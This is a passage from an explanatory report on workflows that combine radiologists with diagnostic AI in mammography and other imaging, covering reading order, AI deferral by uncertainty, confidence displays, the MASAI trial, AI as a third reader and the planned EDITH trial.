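| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |

The second and third rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable. Radiologists who answered first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with answering first, seeing the AI from the start led to two more correct answers per 100 when the AI was right and four fewer when it was wrong, so it would be the better design for an AI that is right more than about two-thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here, because answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

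The read-first group hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers and about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. By contrast, the prostate radiologists in Chen's experiment, who also answered first, changed their minds in 20% of disagreements. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists who had already answered followed wrong advice almost as often as those who saw it before answering. The read-first group may have revised less because reopening a list of 33 answers is more work than reconsidering a single diagnosis. If so, how well answering first prevents automation bias depends partly on how easy it is to revise an answer.

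The order also mattered less when flagged findings needed immediate care. For these findings, 67% of answers agreed with the AI when radiologists saw its output from the start, and 65% did when they answered first. For other flagged findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive, but a specialist considering an operation may be less swayed by an early flag than a reader working through routine findings.

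The risk of reading first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's advice too little weight. In the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants kept giving weight to their first opinions even though the AI was often more accurate. Kovach and colleagues point out that overconfidence can both distort the first opinion and make people hold on to it. In Fogliato's study, participants who read first were also less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital that adopts this design may therefore need a fixed rule for getting another opinion.

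Reading first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. It also produces the record of independent opinions that a hospital needs to measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's.

For lung CT, most of the evidence concerns the opposite design, in which radiologists see the AI's marks while reading the scan. In two studies reviewed in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, seeing the marks raised radiologists' sensitivity for lung cancer by 3 to 7 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 6 to 8. If 1% of the people screened had lung cancer, radiologists using the AI would find less than one extra cancer per 1,000 people and raise about 60 to 80 more false alarms. Both studies compared reading with the AI to reading without it, so they can't show whether having radiologists read the scan before seeing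 the marks would have prevented some of the false alarms.

### Leaving confident cases to the AI

Instead of combining two opinions, a hospital can also let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and have people read the rest. An early system of this kind, CoDoC, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, learned from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician. Agarwal's team also calculated that dividing the cases was the better approach for chest X-rays.

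Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tested the idea on 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018 (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). For each mammogram, the AI gave a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers chose the cut-offs using half of the women and tested them on the other half.

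Of the uncertainty measures they tried, the researchers chose the entropy of the AI's mean score for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, the standard formula is

entropy = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 when p is 10% and to 0.08 when p is 1%. Low entropy therefore means the score is close to 0% or 100%, but the score can still be wrong. For example, an AI that gives a cancer a score near 0% will appear certain.

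| | Hybrid strategy | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The AI would have decided 38% of the cases alone. Its AUC was 0.96 in those cases and 0.87 in the cases where its predictions were uncertain, so the uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. When its predictions were certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists.

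Two invasive cancers show how the strategy is meant to work. The AI's scores were too low for a recall, but its predictions were uncertain, so the mammograms would have gone to radiologists, who had recalled both women in the original screening. The strategy would have missed one cancer found at screening, a DCIS that appeared as calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. The AI predicted with high certainty that she didn't need a recall, even though her mammogram had been ambiguous to the original radiologists. One had seen nothing wrong, the other had been suspicious, and arbitration had led to the recall.

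These results come from a simulation that reused the decisions radiologists made when they read every mammogram. In live care, they would read only the cases the AI classed as uncertain, and might read them differently. They probably wouldn't need to adjust to a higher cancer rate, since cancer was about as common in the uncertain cases (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). But younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group, so radiologists' workload would fall less in a programme that screens many of them.

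The AI would also have made 19% of the recalls without any radiologist. Verboom told AJMC that such a recall is harder to explain to the woman, and that a radiologist could review these few cases. Her team prefers a version, quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, in which the AI decides alone only when it is certain that the risk is low. A specialist would then never face an unexplained recall, but nobody would check the scans the AI confidently cleared.

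*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated nearly the reverse for liver cancer. In the best of its four strategies, radiologists checked the images in which one AI model found no lesion and those for which another advised against recall. Sensitivity was no worse than with the original method, specificity was better and the workload fell by 54.5%. This strategy has radiologists concentrate on the AI's negative results, which the mammography experiments suggest readers accept too readily.

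For an indeterminate lesion, deferral may mean that the specialist decides without the AI. That prevents a middling score from misleading the specialist, but it also loses any useful information the score might have provided.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Software can label uncertain results instead of withholding them. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented a system with three zones at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. A "rule-in" zone marks positive results that the system classifies as reliable, a "rule-out" zone marks reliable negative ones, and an uncertain zone marks results for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. The design is meant to reduce both errors, trusting the AI when it is unreliable and doubting it when it is reliable.

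Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results for screening mammograms.

| | Sensitivity | Negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

This is a conference result. The article gives the last sensitivity as 93% in its summary but 95% in its text, and doesn't say how many readers or cases were included. Specificity, PPV and AUC did not differ significantly, but a small study could easily miss a real difference in any of them.

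The last column also shows that the test differed greatly from ordinary screening. Readers found 62% of cancers, and only 66% of their negative results were correct, so roughly half of the mammograms must have shown cancer, assuming a reasonable specificity. In a screening population, more than 99% of negative results would be correct with or without the zones. Bahl said larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations are still needed.

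Telling radiologists to ignore the AI in the uncertain zone makes sense if results there have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The "intermediate risk" results in the UCLA comparison came fairly close, at 0.7. If the zone also included results with a ratio of 2 or 3, ignoring them would waste evidence. A hospital can check the ratios by counting the cancers and benign lesions in each zone.

Showing radiologists a confidence score may not be enough to make them use it. Fogliato and colleagues displayed a score for every finding and added a red triangle when it reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share reporting a finding was 20% when the score was 55% to 59% and 48% when it was 60% to 65%. A difference of a few points can't justify such a jump, so the triangle probably caused much of it. The jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who gave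 their own answer before seeing the AI's. Much of the automation bias may therefore remain if a display keeps a prominent flag beside the uncertainty estimate.

Uncertainty displays could help with treatment decisions as well as recall, because a specialist can compare a probability with the treatment threshold. This comparison requires a probability calibrated on patients with similar lesions. A label such as "reliable positive" is not enough, because a lesion with a 30% chance of cancer and one with an 80% chance may need different next steps.

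### Setting the number of readers by risk

The strongest evidence for any of these designs comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

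About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader. The AI's score determined how many readers each mammogram had, but radiologists still decided whom to recall.

The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, for the whole trial. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

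| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators had agreed to call AI-supported screening no worse if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the uncertainty range, from 35% lower to 18% higher, stayed within that limit. Radiologists also did 44.2% less reading. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as established.

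The rates work out to about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may have been overdiagnosed. The trial's next-round results would help to separate these explanations, because doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time if earlier detection accounts for most of the extra ones.

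The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the matter either. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. If the AI group had found its extra cancers without a reduction in interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and overdiagnosed cancers would raise sensitivity as much as dangerous ones.

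Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. The AI could still have found more harmless DCIS. DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so few cases appear between screenings. The published figures imply only about seven in-situ interval cancers in the AI group and four in the other group. With so few missed cases to count, sensitivity for DCIS is high in almost any programme, including one that overdiagnoses many women.

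MASAI combined two changes, fewer readers for low-risk mammograms and AI marks for everyone, so it cannot show which one helped. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

Other live programmes have used AI in different ways. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, and from Denmark's national programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which single readers had AI support.

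| | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 5.7 | 6.7 | From 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000 |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | About 20.5% lower |
| AI-STREAM | 5.01 | 5.70 | No significant change |

None of these three studies randomly assigned women, so differences in the women, radiologists or years compared may explain part of the gains. Still, detection rose in all three without more recalls, which makes it less likely that MASAI's result depended on one hospital or one product. The review also calculated an average across MASAI, AI-STREAM and the Stockholm trial but advises against using it, because the three trials addressed different questions.

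Simulations go further by removing human readers from low-risk cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Chae and Michael Yao (2026), describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated as high risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI does not support this step, because every woman in the trial had at least one human reader.

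### Sending disagreements to another reader or another test

When two opinions conflict, a hospital can investigate further. This mainly targets automation neglect, since the first clinician can no longer dismiss a flag alone. The panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen worked this way, as did a German programme described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists there read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus conference, where the AI's marks were visible.

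| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and the AI | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

The AI's flags led to about 15 extra recalls and 86 extra discussions for each additional cancer detected. Unlike the MASAI design, this workflow gives radiologists more work.

The German panel recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 4.6% in Stockholm and 4.1% in Aberdeen. The number of cancers found per 100 such flags differed much less, at 1.2 in Germany, 1.0 in Stockholm and 0.8 in Aberdeen. This suggests that the stricter panels still recalled most of the women whose cancers a recall could confirm. The comparison is rough because the AI-only cancers number just 10, 19 and 11, and the programmes used different software and operating points.

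All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A rule for handling disagreements should therefore cover cases that only a radiologist finds suspicious as well as those that only the AI flags.

Replacing one radiologist with the AI creates more disagreements. In Stockholm, arbitration would have risen by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In the same study, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion from an AI as after one from a person. But the AI's operating point was poorly chosen and it gave more false alarms, so final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

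A biopsy can settle a disagreement that another reading of the same image cannot. For the example lesion, the earlier calculations lead to a biopsy if either the AI or the specialist suspects cancer. If their errors are independent, doctors would biopsy about 420 of every 1,000 such lesions, including 94 of the 100 cancers. The other 580 patients, 6 of them with cancer, would have a repeat scan. If the AI and the specialist mostly miss the same cancers, 14 cancers would be left for the repeat scan instead of 6. Because the biopsy result comes before any operation, this version of the workflow directly affects treatment.

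When a biopsy is too risky, an early repeat scan can provide the new evidence instead. The reasoning for ordering either one automatically after a disagreement is sound, but the live studies above tested only extra readers. They do not show how many patients would avoid unneeded treatment with either approach.

### Reviewing rejected flags and training readers

Hospitals can also try to improve decisions by checking what happened to patients after a clinician rejected the AI's flag. Such an audit would show whether the clinicians, the software or both need correcting.

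Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined five years of records on AI and lung clots, using later scans to check cases where the AI and radiologist disagreed. The results depended on which of the two had reported the clot, so an audit should count the two kinds of disagreement separately. The audit could also help show whether radiologists who reject fewer flags over time are learning or deferring too much. Among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, disagreement fell and later rose again, perhaps because they had deferred too much at first.

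The main obstacle to judging readers' rejections in screening is the small number of cancers. At the rates in the London study, a centre that screens 10,000 women a year would reject about 530 AI flags, and about 20 of those women would have cancer within 39 months. The centre could use these cases to estimate roughly how often women with rejected flags have cancer, with a plausible range of about 2% to 6%. But ten readers would average only about two of these cancers each, far too few to judge any of them individually. A centre can quickly see that one reader rejects more flags than the others, but it may need many years to learn whether that reader is wrong to do so.

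Indeterminate lesions are easier to audit because cancer is more common among them and biopsies or repeat scans give answers within months. The results will still omit patients who have neither test, so a hospital should follow some of the lesions that both the AI and the specialist considered benign.

Trainees would learn to accept every AI flag if their teaching set contained only flagged cancers that readers had dismissed. In London, readers rejected about 25 false alarms for each cancer, and a useful set would come with a note of this ratio, even if it included extra cancers for practice. It would also include AI all-clears that readers had overruled, both rightly and wrongly.

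There is little direct evidence that such training works. In Chen's prostate experiment, radiologists received overall accuracy figures for themselves and the AI, but their accuracy did not improve. Case-by-case feedback might work better because it can show which image features made a flag right or wrong, but the experiment did not test it.

Software updates can also make past disagreements a poor guide. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the AI used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, and the older one to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that assigns a second reader only at the top score would send different women to that reader after an update, under the same rule.

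### The EDITH trial in Britain

A much larger trial of two of these designs, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), started recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Cambridge is the first of 30 planned sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), listed a planned start in May.

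The investigators aim to include 660,000 women and will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arms.

| Arm | First step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Two people read the mammogram | Arbitration if they disagree |
| AI after the reader | One person reads the mammogram | The AI looks for missed cancers, and disagreements go to arbitration |
| AI before the reader | The AI rates the likelihood of cancer | One person reads low-likelihood mammograms and two read the others, knowing the AI's rating |

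In the third arm, a very high score always leads to arbitration, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. People make the final decision in every arm. Each centre will use one AI product, and readers may have a short period to get used to its results before the main trial begins, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

The investigators will consider one more cancer found per 1,000 women worthwhile and up to two more recalls per 1,000 acceptable. The German programme with AI as a third reader found about 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 9.7 more, so it would have met neither threshold. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but its interim recall rates differed by about two per 1,000, which is at the limit.

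Recruitment for EDITH is due to last until November 2028. The investigators will first report cancers found and women recalled, before they know how many interval cancers occurred. The final analysis will wait until all the women have had another screening or more than three years of follow-up, so it is unlikely before late 2031. EDITH has separate arms for AI before and after the human reader, so the investigators can test how the order affects recall in live care, although the arms also differ in how many people read each mammogram. They also plan to record how readers' behaviour varies with the AI product and its threshold, and with the readers' experience and the time they have spent reading.
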